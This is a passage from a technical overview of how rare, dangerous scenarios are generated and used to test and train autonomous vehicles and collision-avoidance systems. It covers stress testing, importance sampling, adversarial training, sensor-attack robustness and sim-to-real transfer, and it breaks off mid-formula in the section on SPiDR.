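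Without the likelihood term, the search would be too easy to be useful. *Adaptive Stress Testing* points out that an oncoming car can always swerve across at the last moment and cause a collision that nobody could prevent.

That paper reports tests of ACAS X prototypes, done for the FAA while the system was still in development. The learner had no access to the internals of the collision-avoidance software, so it controlled the simulator's random numbers, which determined how the pilots flew when they had no instruction to follow. The starting positions came from an encounter model and were already likely to lead to a near mid-air collision. The search found a near mid-air collision in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 between three. With the same computing time, plain sampling of two-aircraft encounters found none.

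Many of the failures were of little practical interest. In some, a pilot flew the opposite way from the instruction for several seconds before obeying it. In others, an aircraft in level flight suddenly climbed or dived towards another as they were about to pass. ACAS X could guard against sudden manoeuvres by intervening earlier, but it would then issue more needless alerts, so it matters how rare these manoeuvres are.

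One important failure involved three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so each of the three could receive conflicting messages from the other two. All three then got the same instruction, and following it brought them together without any vertical separation. The developers already knew this could happen and were working on it, so the failure is good evidence that the search can find real design faults, although this one wasn't new.

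The researchers also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side and rewarded the learner for finding near mid-air collisions that happened with only one of the two systems. From 2,700 starting situations, the learner found 28 that happened only with ACAS X and 39 that happened only with TCAS. Failing to find a collision doesn't prove that none is possible, because the learner may have missed it.

### A commercial truck

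For years, most tests of such searches used simple driver models. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied two such searches to the driving software of a commercial autonomous truck. In the simulation, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway, and the search adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. For a vehicle 50 metres ahead, the typical error along the road was 2 metres. With errors drawn at random, the truck had no collisions in 2,000 episodes, while the rule-based Intelligent Driver Model had collisions in 40%.

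Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 episodes, but nearly all the collisions followed a similar pattern. The researchers also used a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to turn random noise into samples resembling its training data. They started with 500 random sequences of errors, kept the 30% that brought the vehicles closest together, retrained the model on those and repeated the process. The finished model generated 300 episodes, including nine collisions and ten near misses (episodes in which the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds). These collisions were more varied than those from adaptive stress testing, and the errors that caused them were much more probable. In four of the nine, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the collision. The researchers blamed the other five on the driving software.

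The 3% collision rate applies only to the generated episodes. It can't be used to estimate how often the truck would crash, because the researchers did not weight the episodes and they based the size of the errors on a safety requirement, not on measurements of a real sensor. Even so, nine varied collisions are probably worth more to the truck's developers than 284 near-copies. Each cost about 52 cents of computing to find, compared with 2 cents for adaptive stress testing, but both amounts are trivial.

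The settings used in adaptive stress testing also affect what it finds. When Warner and colleagues raised the penalty for ending without a collision from 1,000 to 10,000, the share of episodes with a collision rose from 72% to 96%, but the errors that led to those collisions were much less probable.

### Dense reinforcement learning

The curse of rarity also affects the search program, because when it controls the cars around a vehicle under test, most moments don't affect whether that vehicle crashes. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) removes those moments from the training data. A separate calculation estimates at each step whether a crash is possible within about a second. The program discards the steps where it isn't and joins the rest as if they were consecutive.

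In one generated crash, a car cut in front of the test vehicle and made it brake. After 28 uneventful steps, or 2.8 seconds, another car moved into the test vehicle's path from behind and the two collided. The program drops the uneventful steps, so the reward for the crash passes directly from the second car's move back to the first car's. In this experiment it dropped 99.3% of all steps. The learner then became steadily better at causing crashes, while a learner trained on all the data made no progress.

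After a preliminary exercise in causing crashes, the main experiment had the surrounding cars drive normally almost all the time. The learner chose when one of them should do something dangerous, and with what probability. Because the natural and altered probabilities of each manoeuvre were both known, importance sampling could recover the natural crash rate. On a simulated stretch of two-lane highway, the test vehicle crashed in 0.32% of trials, about 20,000 times as often as in natural traffic, and after weighting, this rate matched the natural one.

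Estimating the rate to within 30% (with 90% confidence) took 91,000 trials on average, compared with 190 million in natural traffic. Making crashes 20,000 times as frequent therefore reduced the number of trials only about 2,100-fold. If the crashes had all had equal weights, about 9,400 trials would have been enough, so their unequal weights explain most of the tenfold difference.

Feng and colleagues also had the problem of missed failures. In one version, the learner gathered training data with the same policy it was improving. The crash rate rose during training, which looked like success, but the finished sampler underestimated the vehicle's true crash rate. They solved this by gathering the data with a fixed policy that kept exploring.

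They then tested a real car, a Lincoln MKZ hybrid running the open-source driving software Autoware, on a 4-kilometre highway track at Ypsilanti and an urban track at Ann Arbor, both in Michigan. All the other cars were virtual. A computer synchronised their positions with the real car's and fed them to its driving software, so the car braked and swerved in response to them. The crash-rate estimate reached the same precision after 156 tests on the highway track and 117 on the urban one. The researchers estimated that this would take 25 million and 21 million tests in natural traffic, which would make the method more than 100,000 times faster.

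The University of Michigan's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) presents this as a 99.99% cut in testing miles. The comparison doesn't count the simulations needed to train the virtual cars. Nobody drove the 20-odd million ordinary tests, so only the simulations confirm that the weighted crash rate is correct. The number of crashes on the tracks must also have been small, since the stated precision takes only about 25 on each track if all crashes have equal weight. If 5% of the crashes the sampler produces were of one type, there would be a 28% chance that 25 crashes included none of that type.

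Feng and colleagues studied testing and left training on the generated near misses to future work. In Tsinghua University's *Accelerated crash tests for autonomous vehicles*, Feng said that such research will be critical for the manufacturers, governments and insurers who decide whether these vehicles are ready. According to the article, it is still unclear how far national testing authorities will accept the method in place of road tests.

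### Changing how the encounter starts

A search for dangerous encounters may find few if it starts from recorded scenes. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (Wu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 20% of the recordings in a large public Waymo driving dataset, the main vehicle never moves, and in 30% no other road user is within 10 metres at the start. The paper's scenario generator, AdvScene, therefore changes the starting scene and leaves all driving policies unchanged.

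AdvScene is a diffusion model that first learns to produce realistic scenes. The researchers then further train the part that places an additional vehicle and chooses its destination. A simulator plays out each scene, and the model receives the highest reward if the tested car drives into another vehicle, a smaller reward if it nearly does, and a penalty if the scene is invalid, for example because the added vehicle is placed off the road or collides with the tested car within the first second.

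Across 12 combinations of driving policies, the tested car came within three seconds of hitting something in 5.6% of scenes with starts generated by AdvScene, up from 1.3% with recorded starts. It caused a collision in 0.97% of scenes, up from 0.15%. The other drivers are not trying to cause a crash, though in three of the 12 combinations they drive aggressively because their training penalised collisions only lightly. The added danger comes from how the scene starts, which makes the scene more believable than a deliberate attack. AdvScene's main weakness is that it mostly learns the faults of one driving policy and does not transfer to others. An agent's faults change as it trains, so its developers would have to keep retraining the generator.

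### Working backwards from a collision

A generator can also start from the collision and work out what led to it. *Collision Snapshot Guided Time-Reversed Safety-Critical Scenario Generation* (Kim and Choi, 2026) does this with a method called COSTER. It takes a recorded scene and predicts, for each small patch of road, how likely a vehicle is to be there and how fast it would be going. It picks the moment when the speeds around the target car are hardest to predict, on the theory that collisions are more likely when speeds vary. It then inserts a new vehicle touching the target, with a position and speed that are likely according to the predictions. A neural network trained to reconstruct vehicles' past movements traces the new vehicle's path back to the start of the scene.

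COSTER could create a collision from 74% of recorded scenes. Two methods that redirect a car already in the scene succeeded in about 9%, because there is often no suitable car nearby. An earlier method that worked backwards from a randomly placed vehicle reached 61%, but the new vehicle left the road in 62% of its scenes, compared with 10% of COSTER's.

Kim and Choi also tested whether the scenes are useful for training, which few of these studies do. They trained driving agents on 1,000 scenes from each source and tested them on recorded scenes, both a random selection and a harder set chosen for its high risk:

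| Training scenes | Collision rate, normal scenes | Collision rate, hard scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded scenes, unchanged | 0.17 | 0.32 |
| An existing car redirected (CAT) | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| An existing car redirected (SEAL) | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Backwards from a random position (Adv-BMT) | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| COSTER | 0.15 | 0.22 |

Training with COSTER reduced collisions in the hard scenes by about a third. The improvement in normal scenes was small enough to be chance, but there was no sign of harm. Scenes from the random method always ended in a collision but often looked absurd, and agents trained on them did worse than agents that had seen no artificial danger.

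However, these agents drove poorly, and even the best hit something in 22% of the hard scenes. It is unclear whether an agent that already drives well would gain as much. COSTER also had an advantage in the table because it supplied up to five versions of the new vehicle's path for each scene. With one version, the collision rate in hard scenes was 24%, so the extra variety explains only a little of the gain.

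### The Waymo World Model

The generators so far produce positions and movements. Waymo (2026) announced one in February that produces what a car's sensors would record. The Waymo World Model is built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional scenes and learned from a very large collection of videos. Waymo adapted it to generate matching images from its cars' cameras and lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Engineers can control a scene in three ways:

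- by changing what Waymo's own car does, for example to see whether it could safely have gone ahead where it gave way;
- by changing the roads, traffic lights and other road users;
- by describing the weather, the time of day or a whole scene in words.

Waymo's examples include a vehicle driving the wrong way, a truck blocking the road, a tornado and an elephant. Its cars have never recorded some of these, so the model relies on what it learned from other videos. The company can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into a simulation of what its own sensors would have recorded.

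The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* notes that Waymo published no benchmark results or independent evaluation with the announcement. Waymo's examples show that the model can produce convincing pictures of rare events. Whether a simulated wrong-way driver brakes and swerves as a real one would matters more for training an agent to deal with other drivers, and the announcement includes no measurements of that. It also gives no probabilities for the generated scenes, which are needed to calculate a crash rate from them.

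By August 2026, Waymo had described a second system, the Waymo Critic, which looks for poor driving on the road and in tens of billions of simulated miles. Engineers cannot review every scene at that volume, so the value of simulating rare events depends partly on how well the Critic evaluates them.

### Situations that are hard but solvable

A generator rewarded for the agent's failures can maximize its reward by making success impossible. Unsupervised environment design is a family of methods that avoids this by rewarding the generator for regret, the difference between the best score any policy could achieve in a situation and the agent's actual score.

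| Situation | Agent's score | Best possible score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 0.95 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Tree falls just in front of the car | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Oncoming car drifts into the lane | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.7 |

A generator that selects scenarios with low scores would pick the falling tree, from which the agent can learn nothing, while one that selects for high regret would pick the drifting car. As the agent learns to handle drifting cars, its regret in those scenarios falls and the generator selects others, so the training adapts to the agent's weaknesses without an engineer having to plan it.

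The best possible score is usually unknown, so a common substitute is the score of a second agent that trains in the same situations. If the second agent fails too, the estimated regret is zero, and the generator won't favor that situation even if a better policy could have solved it. Regret also doesn't depend on how likely a situation is, so an absurd situation can have high regret as long as some policy could solve it.

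### Implausible, unavoidable or all alike

The main difficulty with all these methods is that the easiest failures to find are often useless for training. They may be too implausible ever to happen, impossible to avoid, or copies of each other. Each problem needs its own check, because a set of scenes can pass one check and fail the others.

To check plausibility, engineers can fit a model to recorded behaviour, calculate how likely the counterpart's movements are under it, and compare the result with that for real manoeuvres held out of the fitting. If a generated swerve is less likely than all of 100,000 held-out manoeuvres, real manoeuvres that extreme probably occur fewer than 3 times in 100,000. Rejecting everything below that level would also remove many genuine emergencies, so it is safer to use likelihood to decide how often the agent practises a scene, and to reject only what breaks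 the laws of physics.

The check also depends on the model's accuracy. The ACAS X researchers concluded that sudden dives at passing aircraft were even rarer than their encounter model implied, because their simulator left out the traffic warnings that alert real pilots beforehand. Comparing averages is an even weaker check. Kim and Choi measured how closely the accelerations across all their scenes matched recorded accelerations, but a set of scenes can match well overall and still contain some impossible ones.

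A harm is avoidable if some policy could have prevented it. Engineers can check this by replaying the scene with other policies, or by calculating whether the vehicle could have braked in time. The answer depends on when the encounter starts. A car travelling at 20 metres per second that can brake at 7 metres per second squared needs about 29 metres to stop, so it cannot stop in time if a child runs out from between parked vehicles 15 metres ahead. If the car had slowed to 14 metres per second before reaching them, it could have stopped in 14 metres by braking as soon as the child appeared.

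The four "unavoidable" truck collisions have the same ambiguity. Warner and colleagues counted a collision as unavoidable if preventing it required braking harder than the truck could. On average, the truck reached this point 0.23 seconds before impact, whereas the time to collision had fallen below 1.5 seconds more than two seconds before impact. A truck that had reacted to the earlier sign might have avoided some of the four.

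The opposite mistake is to use a policy that has access to the counterpart's upcoming actions. Such a policy can avoid almost anything by slowing down in advance, so the comparison should include only policies that have no more information than the agent.

Assigning fault is a quicker but rougher check. AdvScene counts the tested car as at fault in any collision that involves its front edge while it is moving, even if another vehicle has just cut in too closely to avoid. Even so, the check showed a large difference between AdvScene and a rival method that simply placed vehicles close to the tested car. The rival method produced more than twice as many collisions, but the tested car was at fault in only a tenth of them, compared with almost a quarter for AdvScene. Unavoidable collisions can stay in the training set if the agent can learn to make them less severe.

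Coverage is the hardest of the three to check, because nobody has a list of all the ways to fail. Engineers can sort the failures into groups, as Warner and colleagues did with the errors that caused the truck's collisions, and repeat the search from different starting points to see whether new groups appear. The Good–Turing estimate approximates the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind as the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of failures. If 100 failures include eight kinds that occurred only once, that chance is about 8%.

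The estimate covers only failures that the generator can produce. COSTER inserts only vehicles, so even a million of its scenes with no new kind of failure would not show how the agent responds to a cyclist who swerves into its path.

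## Training on rare events without spoiling ordinary behaviour

Once engineers have dangerous scenes to train on, they must decide how many to mix with ordinary ones. ACAS X avoided this choice because its designers gave the program the probability of every movement directly. A neural network that learns from samples gets these probabilities only through how often events appear in the samples. If one training scene in ten is an emergency, the network will learn a policy suited to a world where emergencies are that common.

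### How the mixture changes the best action

Suppose an evasive action costs 1 and always works, while a crash that the agent fails to avoid costs 10,000. A warning sign, such as a car drifting towards the lane line, appears in every dangerous scene and in 1% of safe ones. If a share p of all scenes is dangerous, then

P(danger | sign) = p / [p + 0.01(1 − p)].

In real traffic, let p be one in 100,000. The probability of danger after the sign is then about 0.001, so the expected loss from ignoring the sign is about 10 and the agent should evade. In a training set where one scene in ten is dangerous, the probability is about 0.92 and the expected loss is about 9,200, so the agent should still evade. The extra emergencies make danger after the sign over 900 times as likely in training, but the best action is the same because the sign is strong evidence of danger.

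The mixture does damage when the evidence is weaker. In fog, the agent might make out only a vaguer sign, which appears in every dangerous scene and in half of the safe ones. In real traffic, the probability of danger after this sign is about 0.00002. The expected loss from ignoring it is 0.2, so the agent should carry on. In the training set, the probability is 0.18 and the expected loss is about 1,800, so the agent learns to evade. On the road, this habit would prevent ten crashes per million foggy scenes but cause 500,000 needless evasions.

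Engineers can correct for the mixture with the same weights that importance sampling uses in testing. Each dangerous scene gets a weight of 0.00001/0.1 = 0.0001, and each safe scene gets 0.99999/0.9, or about 1.11. Out of 1,000 training scenes, the 100 dangerous ones have a total weight of 0.01, and the 450 safe ones with the vague sign have a total of 500. The dangerous scenes make up 0.01/500.01, or 0.00002, of this combined weight, as in real traffic.

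The extra emergencies are still useful after weighting. A crash in training now counts for 10,000 × 0.0001 = 1, about as much as a needless evasion. Training therefore involves frequent, modest penalties instead of very rare, enormous ones, which keeps the average penalty the same but greatly reduces the noise.

However, setting the weights requires knowing the real rate of danger. If one foggy scene in 10,000 were dangerous, rather than one in 100,000, the expected loss from ignoring the vague sign would be 2, and the agent should evade. For an encounter with no base rate, the agent's caution would depend on whatever rate the engineers chose.

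### The seesaw problem

Weighting sets how much each scene counts in training, but all the scenes train the same network, so a change that fixes its behaviour in one scene can spoil it in another. Henry Liu, who directs Mcity, the University of Michigan's test track for automated vehicles, calls this the seesaw problem. In University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars*, he describes how engineers find a fault and train on simulated variations of it. Later, another aspect of the same fault appears, or a completely new fault does. In a system already in service, this can be a case of forgetting, the loss of an earlier skill through later training.

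A toy example is a car that brakes hard whenever another vehicle is less than 20 metres ahead. It hits a vehicle that cuts in at 25 metres, so its developers train it on many such crashes, and the threshold for braking rises to 40 metres. The cut-in crashes stop, but the car now also brakes hard for vehicles that merge harmlessly at 35 metres, and the driver behind runs into it.

Liu, with colleagues at Michigan and researchers from Tsinghua University, proposed a remedy in *Nature Communications* in 2026. Developers could design a new network, which is slow and expensive, or change the training data. The researchers combined crashes with near misses, whereas developers' instinct is to add crashes alone. According to the Center for Connected and Automated Transportation's *Self-driving cars*, the researchers' framework generates these scenes in simulation and gives them priority over routine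 driving.

Liu says near misses are a thousand times as common as crashes in simulated testing, so training on both eases the curse of rarity. If crashes alone provided useful data in one training batch in 10,000, adding near misses would raise this to almost one in ten.

Unlike a crash, a near miss also contains a manoeuvre that worked. In the toy example, a near miss in which the car eased off at 35 metres and got through would be evidence against changing the braking distance by so much. This is probably why the mixture reduces the seesawing. But if near misses outnumber crashes by a thousand to one, an agent that copied its behaviour in them would still crash about once in every 1,000 such situations. With a penalty of 10,000 per crash, that averages 10 per situation, ten times the penalty for evading earlier. The agent needs to learn from near misses how to escape danger, without learning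 that the behaviour leading up to them was safe.

The team tested the approach at Mcity and reported a 90% improvement in the vehicle's safety performance. This figure is hard to interpret because University of Michigan Engineering doesn't define the measure or name the baseline, and a picture caption in its article reads "up to 90%". If the figure means 90% fewer crashes per mile, the value of the result depends on the starting crash rate.

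A separate study, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026), suggests what that rate might be. In its test at Mcity, the car drives a fixed route, and each trial ends when the car crashes or completes a lap. The estimated rate for one driving system was about 3 crashes per 1,000 miles. A 90% cut would reduce that to one crash in about 3,300 miles.

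The same assessment found a fault that developers could easily overcorrect. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout, the tested car kept going because it had the right of way, and this led to several crashes. Developers could train it to stop for every vehicle that edges forward, but it would then stop for many drivers who were about to give way. To check whether a fix avoids this, they would also need results from ordinary roundabout driving. The university's article includes no such results for the near-miss method.

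### Training against an adversary

In adversarial training, a second policy, the adversary, earns reward when the agent fails, so the dangerous scenes adapt to the agent. The two usually alternate, with the adversary training against the current agent and then the agent training against the improved adversary.

An adversary without limits can spoil the agent's training. If it can force a crash whatever the agent does, the agent learns nothing, as when a tree falls just in front of the car. If the agent can avoid the crash only by not driving, it may learn not to drive. Suppose a completed drive scores 1, a crash scores −10,000, and the adversary forces a crash in one drive out of 1,000. Driving then has an expected score of about −9, so the agent does better by staying parked, which scores 0.

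In practice, agents often overreact. *SEAL* (2024) compared driving agents that had trained with and without an adversary. The figures below are averages over its three sets of test results:

| Training | Finished the drive | Crashed | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 35% | 44% | 22% |
| CAT adversary | 33% | 31% | 38% |
| SEAL adversary | 41% | 32% | 25% |

Agents trained against CAT, which redirects a car already in the scene, crashed much less often than agents with no adversarial training. But they left the road so much more often that they finished slightly fewer drives. On crashes alone, CAT would have looked like a clear success, and about as good as SEAL.

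SEAL's agents did better overall but still overreacted in some scenes. *RCG* (2025) describes them swerving into other vehicles or off the road to escape the adversary. Basing the adversary's behaviour on real crashes reduced the problem and raised the success rate by an average of 9.2% across SEAL and CAT.

Another way to restrain the adversary is to change its reward. *Dynamically Expanding Capacity of Autonomous Driving with Near-Miss Focused Training Framework* (2024) treats severe collisions as beyond the car's abilities, so it rewards the attacking vehicle for near misses and then trains the car to evade them.

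Developers can also restrict the adversary to scenes that have a solution. In *From Attacks to Curricula* (2026), agents trained on recorded traffic crashed in 18.7% of test drives, those trained with an unrestricted adversary in 16.0%, and those trained with a restricted one in 14.8%. The difference between the two adversaries is small compared with the variation between runs. The restriction had a clearer effect on learning speed, as agents needed 27% fewer training steps to bring their crash rate below 16%. When the program also chose scenes by how much the agent could learn from them, the crash rate fell to 11.8%, and the agents covered 79% of their routes, up from 74% with recorded traffic.

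### CARRL's limited attacks

A third kind of limit is a budget. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents CARRL, a method that lets the adversary attack only a few times per drive. The adversary corrupts what the car observes rather than acting as another driver, so the experiment covers faulty or manipulated sensors, but the same design could limit a hostile agent.

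The car has to turn left across oncoming traffic at a simulated junction. It observes 26 numbers, including its own speed and the positions and speeds of the six nearest vehicles, and it controls only its acceleration. One drive lasts up to 30 steps and goes as follows:

1. At each step, the adversary decides whether to attack. It may do so at most five times.
2. If it attacks, it chooses an acceleration that it wants the car to adopt, such as full speed ahead.
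3. A program searches for a small change to the 26 numbers that would make the car's policy choose that acceleration.
4. The car acts on the altered numbers, and the adversary scores 1 if there is a collision.

The car's reward at each step is its speed as a fraction of the maximum, minus 1 for a collision. The adversary's reward is deliberately not the exact opposite, because in a zero-sum game the adversary would also gain by slowing the car down and might waste its attacks on that.

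Five attacks per drive produce little data, so the program stores attacked and ordinary steps separately and draws half of each training batch from each store. It doesn't reweight the steps to match their real frequencies. Instead, it limits how much the car's action probabilities may differ between the true and the altered observation, which gives some protection against the car treating every scene as an attack. It measures this difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which SPACeR also uses to keep agents close to human behaviour.

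Wei and colleagues compared CARRL with six other methods, training each from five random starting points. The table gives the collision rate and average speed for CARRL, for SAC-Lag, which adds a safety constraint to standard reinforcement learning and was the best of the others under attack, and for PPO, a widely used standard method:

| Maximum size of attack | CARRL | SAC-Lag | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
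| No attack | 0%, 11.0 m/s | 3.7%, 12.7 m/s | 0%, 13.0 m/s |
| 0.03 | 3.7%, 10.9 m/s | 31.8%, 12.3 m/s | 82.2%, 13.4 m/s |
| 0.05 | 4.4%, 10.9 m/s | 50.5%, 11.7 m/s | 87.3%, 13.4 m/s |
| 0.07 | 38.7%, 11.3 m/s | 61.3%, 11.4 m/s | 90.0%, 13.4 m/s |

The reduction in collisions of at least 22.66% reported in the abstract is a difference in percentage points, from 61.33% to 38.67%. In relative terms, CARRL had 37% fewer collisions than SAC-Lag under the strongest attack and about 90% fewer under the two weaker ones.

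CARRL's ordinary driving was no less safe than PPO's, but it was 15% slower. Wei and colleagues consider this a reasonable trade-off for caution. The slower driving may explain part of CARRL's lower crash rate, but probably not all of it, because under the strongest attack SAC-Lag drove at almost the same speed as CARRL and crashed far more often. A PPO car limited to 11 metres per second would have been a useful comparison.

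Wei and colleagues also removed the budget, so that the adversary could attack at every step. The resulting agent was reckless and crashed more often than CARRL, even with no attack. They attribute this to the shortage of undisturbed driving in its training, which left it without a stable model of normal traffic. They also describe earlier zero-sum training as producing conservative policies, so too much danger in training can make an agent either reckless or overcautious.

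When both agents faced attacks at every step, CARRL's collision rate was 26.83% lower than that of the agent without a budget, but its success rate was also 6.5% lower. If these are also percentage points, the share of drives that ended in neither a collision nor a completed turn was 33 points higher for CARRL. In those drives, the car was presumably still waiting or crossing when time ran out. Running out of time is far better than crashing, but it still means the agent failed to cope with the attack.

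### Correcting a model's own failures

Developers can also disturb ordinary behaviour less by changing only the part of a manoeuvre that went wrong. Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) do this in *RefineDrive* for a driving model that takes a camera image and the car's recent movements and outputs a path for the next four seconds. After training the model to imitate human driving, they ran it on its training scenes and collected the cases where it caused a collision or left the road.

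For each failure, a program works out from the simulator what happened, for example which vehicle the car hit, when, and where that vehicle appears in the image. It then searches a bank of human-driven paths for one that resembles the failed path but would be safe in this scene. Most of these paths come from other scenes, so the program has to simulate each candidate before accepting it. The model trains on the failed path, the diagnosis and the correction. Once in use, it outputs a path without diagnosis or repair.

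An alternative is to train on what the human driver did in the same scene. The human paths scored slightly higher on average than the retrieved ones, 95.8 against 95.4, but training on them helped the model less. They raised its overall NAVSIM benchmark score from 87.7 to 88.2, while the retrieved paths, which make only small corrections, raised it to 88.6. Sun and colleagues think this is because a failed path is often mostly right, so replacing all of it teaches the model needless changes.

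A final stage of reinforcement learning uses a reward in two layers. An unsafe path earns between 0 and 1, depending on how narrowly and how late it became unsafe. A safe path earns between 2 and 2.75, with credit for progress along the route. No amount of progress can therefore make up for a collision. The results show why this matters:

| Training | Collision avoidance | Progress | Overall score |
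|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 98.6 | 81.1 | 87.7 |
| Small corrections | 98.7 | 82.0 | 88.6 |
| Small corrections, then reward for the overall score | 98.2 | 87.2 | 91.1 |
| Small corrections, then layered reward | 98.7 | 87.2 | 91.7 |
| Human paths, then layered reward | 98.1 | 89.0 | 91.6 |

Training directly on the overall score raised it by 2.5 points but made collisions more frequent. The overall scores in the last two rows differ by only 0.1, but the model in the last row scored 1.9 points below perfect on collisions, compared with 1.3 for the model above it. The last model made up the difference by driving further.

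With RefineDrive, the collision score rose by only 0.1 from the first row of the table to the fourth. Most of the gain came from better progress and from staying on the road, which improved from 95.8 to 98.2. The method is a promising way to repair a policy without rewriting it, but NAVSIM is a replay simulation, so these results are weak evidence of whether it helps in encounters where the other agent responds.

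### When an agent is safer because it drives less

An agent can lower its collision rate by doing less of whatever leads to collisions. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Real-AD*, describe a clear case. They were adapting simulated drivers to work from a front-facing camera, which gives a noisier and shorter view than the perfect overhead map the drivers had used before. One of these drivers, ChatScene-SAC, seemed to become much safer:

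| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes ending in a collision | 85% | 33% |
| Average distance per episode | 320 m | 72 m |
| Routes completed per episode | 1.10 | 0.42 |
| Average speed | 17.1 km/h | 14.7 km/h |
| Collisions per km | 11.3 | 25.7 |

An episode also ended if the car stood still for more than 90 seconds or strayed more than 3 metres from the centre of its lane. After the change, most episodes ended without a collision, but the car covered less than a quarter of the former distance, so it had less road on which to crash. Per kilometre, it crashed more than twice as often. Dividing the collision rate by the average distance gives a smaller increase, from 2.7 to 4.6 per km. Huang and colleagues attribute the apparent gain largely to shorter, more cautious episodes. They recognised this because they had recorded distance and completed routes as well as collisions.

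No single number would have caught all the false improvements among these studies, so developers who train an agent on rare events should report several measures together, each for the agent before and after the training:

- harm, both per encounter and per kilometre or hour, with its severity;
- task completion, including speed and how the unfinished attempts ended;
- false alarms, such as the number of needless evasions per 1,000 safe scenes;
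- all of these separately for ordinary scenes at their natural frequency and for rare scenes that were not in the training set.

False alarms are the measure that evaluations most often leave out. Average speed is a poor substitute, because an agent can brake hard for no reason once an hour and still have a normal average. Such braking also endangers the driver behind, who is also a counterpart.

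*World Engine* (2026) describes further training of driving models on generated high-stakes interactions. OpenDriveLab's *World Engine* page reports a 45.5% lower collision rate in an industrial closed-loop simulator and a road test of about 200 km in which the safety driver never had to take over. The reduction in collisions is substantial, but the page's headline results include none for ordinary scenes alone. The road test is too short to show whether ordinary driving got worse, because 200 km without an intervention is compatible with a true rate of one every 67 km.

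## Whether skills learned in simulation carry over to reality

An agent can pass every simulated test because of something that is true only in the simulator. The simulated tyres may grip better than real ones, or the simulated drivers may always brake in time. The sim-to-real gap is the difference this makes to the agent's performance. Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, call it the performance gap and define it for a policy π as

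G(π) = |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|,

where J is the expected return. They describe the aim of transfer as making G small. Taken literally, that is not enough, because an agent that crashes in every simulated drive and every real one has a gap of zero.

The expected return also averages over all drives, so failures in rare encounters barely change it. Suppose an encounter occurs in one drive in 100,000, and the agent always gets through it safely in simulation but always crashes in reality. If a safe drive scores 1 and a crash scores 0, the gap between simulated and real expected return is 0.00001 over all drives, but 1 over drives that include the encounter. Evaluators therefore have to measure the gap on those drives separately.

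### Four sources of the gap

*Physical AI* (2026), an overview of AI for robots, recommends finding the source of a gap before changing anything, because each source needs a different remedy. For agents that meet other agents, there are four main ones:

| Source | Example | How to find it | Usual remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | The real car takes longer to stop | Send both cars the same commands and compare their movements | Fit the simulator to measurements, or randomise its physics |
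| Sensing | Glare hides a cyclist | Compare sensor readings for the same scene | Calibrate the simulated sensors, randomise the images, or adapt perception |
| Communication | A message gives a position that is out of date | Time the messages | Train with realistic delays |
| Counterparts | A real driver speeds up where simulated ones brake | Compare predicted and observed behaviour | Vary the counterparts in training |

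Suppose the simulator lets a car brake at 7 metres per second squared, but the real car manages only 5 on a wet road. An agent travelling at 20 metres per second has learned to brake 30 metres before an obstacle. It stops with a metre to spare in simulation but hits the obstacle at 10 metres per second on the wet road. Engineers who have measured the wet road can correct the simulator. If they can't measure every road, they can use domain randomisation, which trains the agent in many versions of the simulator, in this case with maximum braking between 4 and 8 metres per second squared. An agent that can't tell which version it is in must brake 50 metres ahead to be safe in all of them, which is earlier than most roads require.

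Simulators often leave out physics that affects evasive manoeuvres. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a robot's battery, whose voltage drops under a heavy load, so the motors deliver less force than they would in a simulator that ignores the drop. The effect is greatest when the robot is working at its limit, as it would be when avoiding a collision.

Training cannot fix some sensing gaps. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves that when an agent loses sensors, no policy for the remaining ones can beat the best policy for the full set, however much further training it gets. Whether training can close the gap depends on whether the agent can infer the missing information. It can estimate distance from a single camera image, but the image contains nothing about a car approaching from outside the frame.

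Delays matter more the faster the agents approach each other. At a closing speed of 30 metres per second, the other vehicle's reported position is off by 0.6 metres if the message is 20 milliseconds old, and by 6 metres if it is 200 milliseconds old.

Counterparts are the hardest of the four to simulate accurately. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulated people usually follow preset movements with a few basic reactions, and that a policy can learn to exploit this. Engineers can routinely measure friction or message delays, but they would need to observe many emergencies to measure how people act in them. They can vary the simulated counterparts, as in Gigaflow, where drivers have different rewards, but they can't easily check that the range includes what a real counterpart will do.

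A mistake in the reward can look like any of these gaps, but *Physical AI* and *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) both treat it as a separate source of failure. The driving agent in Tartu that used the oncoming lane to get around the red-light line had satisfied its simulator's definition of obeying the light, so simulating tyres or cameras more accurately would not have fixed the problem.

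### SPiDR and what its guarantee assumes

Domain randomisation is popular because it is simple, but it does not guarantee safety. *SPiDR* (2025), by As, Qu and colleagues, presents a method that adds a safety guarantee while training only in simulation. The agent receives a reward for doing its task and a separate score for unsafe behaviour, and the expected total of that score must stay within a limit d.

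Ordinary domain randomisation applies the budget to the average cost over all versions of the simulator. The paper constructs a case in which this fails. For example, an agent might have two actions that can lead to a rewarding but unsafe state. In every version of the simulator, the first action leads there with a probability of 55% and the second with a probability of 50%, but in reality the probabilities are 60% and 55%. If the budget allows 55%, training selects the first action, which exceeds the budget in reality. Adding more versions of the same kind would not help, because they all underestimate the risk.

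SPiDR makes the agent pay for uncertainty. At each step, several versions of the simulator predict the next state from the same state s and action a. The program adds up the variances of their predictions to get v(s, a), then charges the agent

c̃(s, a) = c(s, a) + λ · v(s, a),

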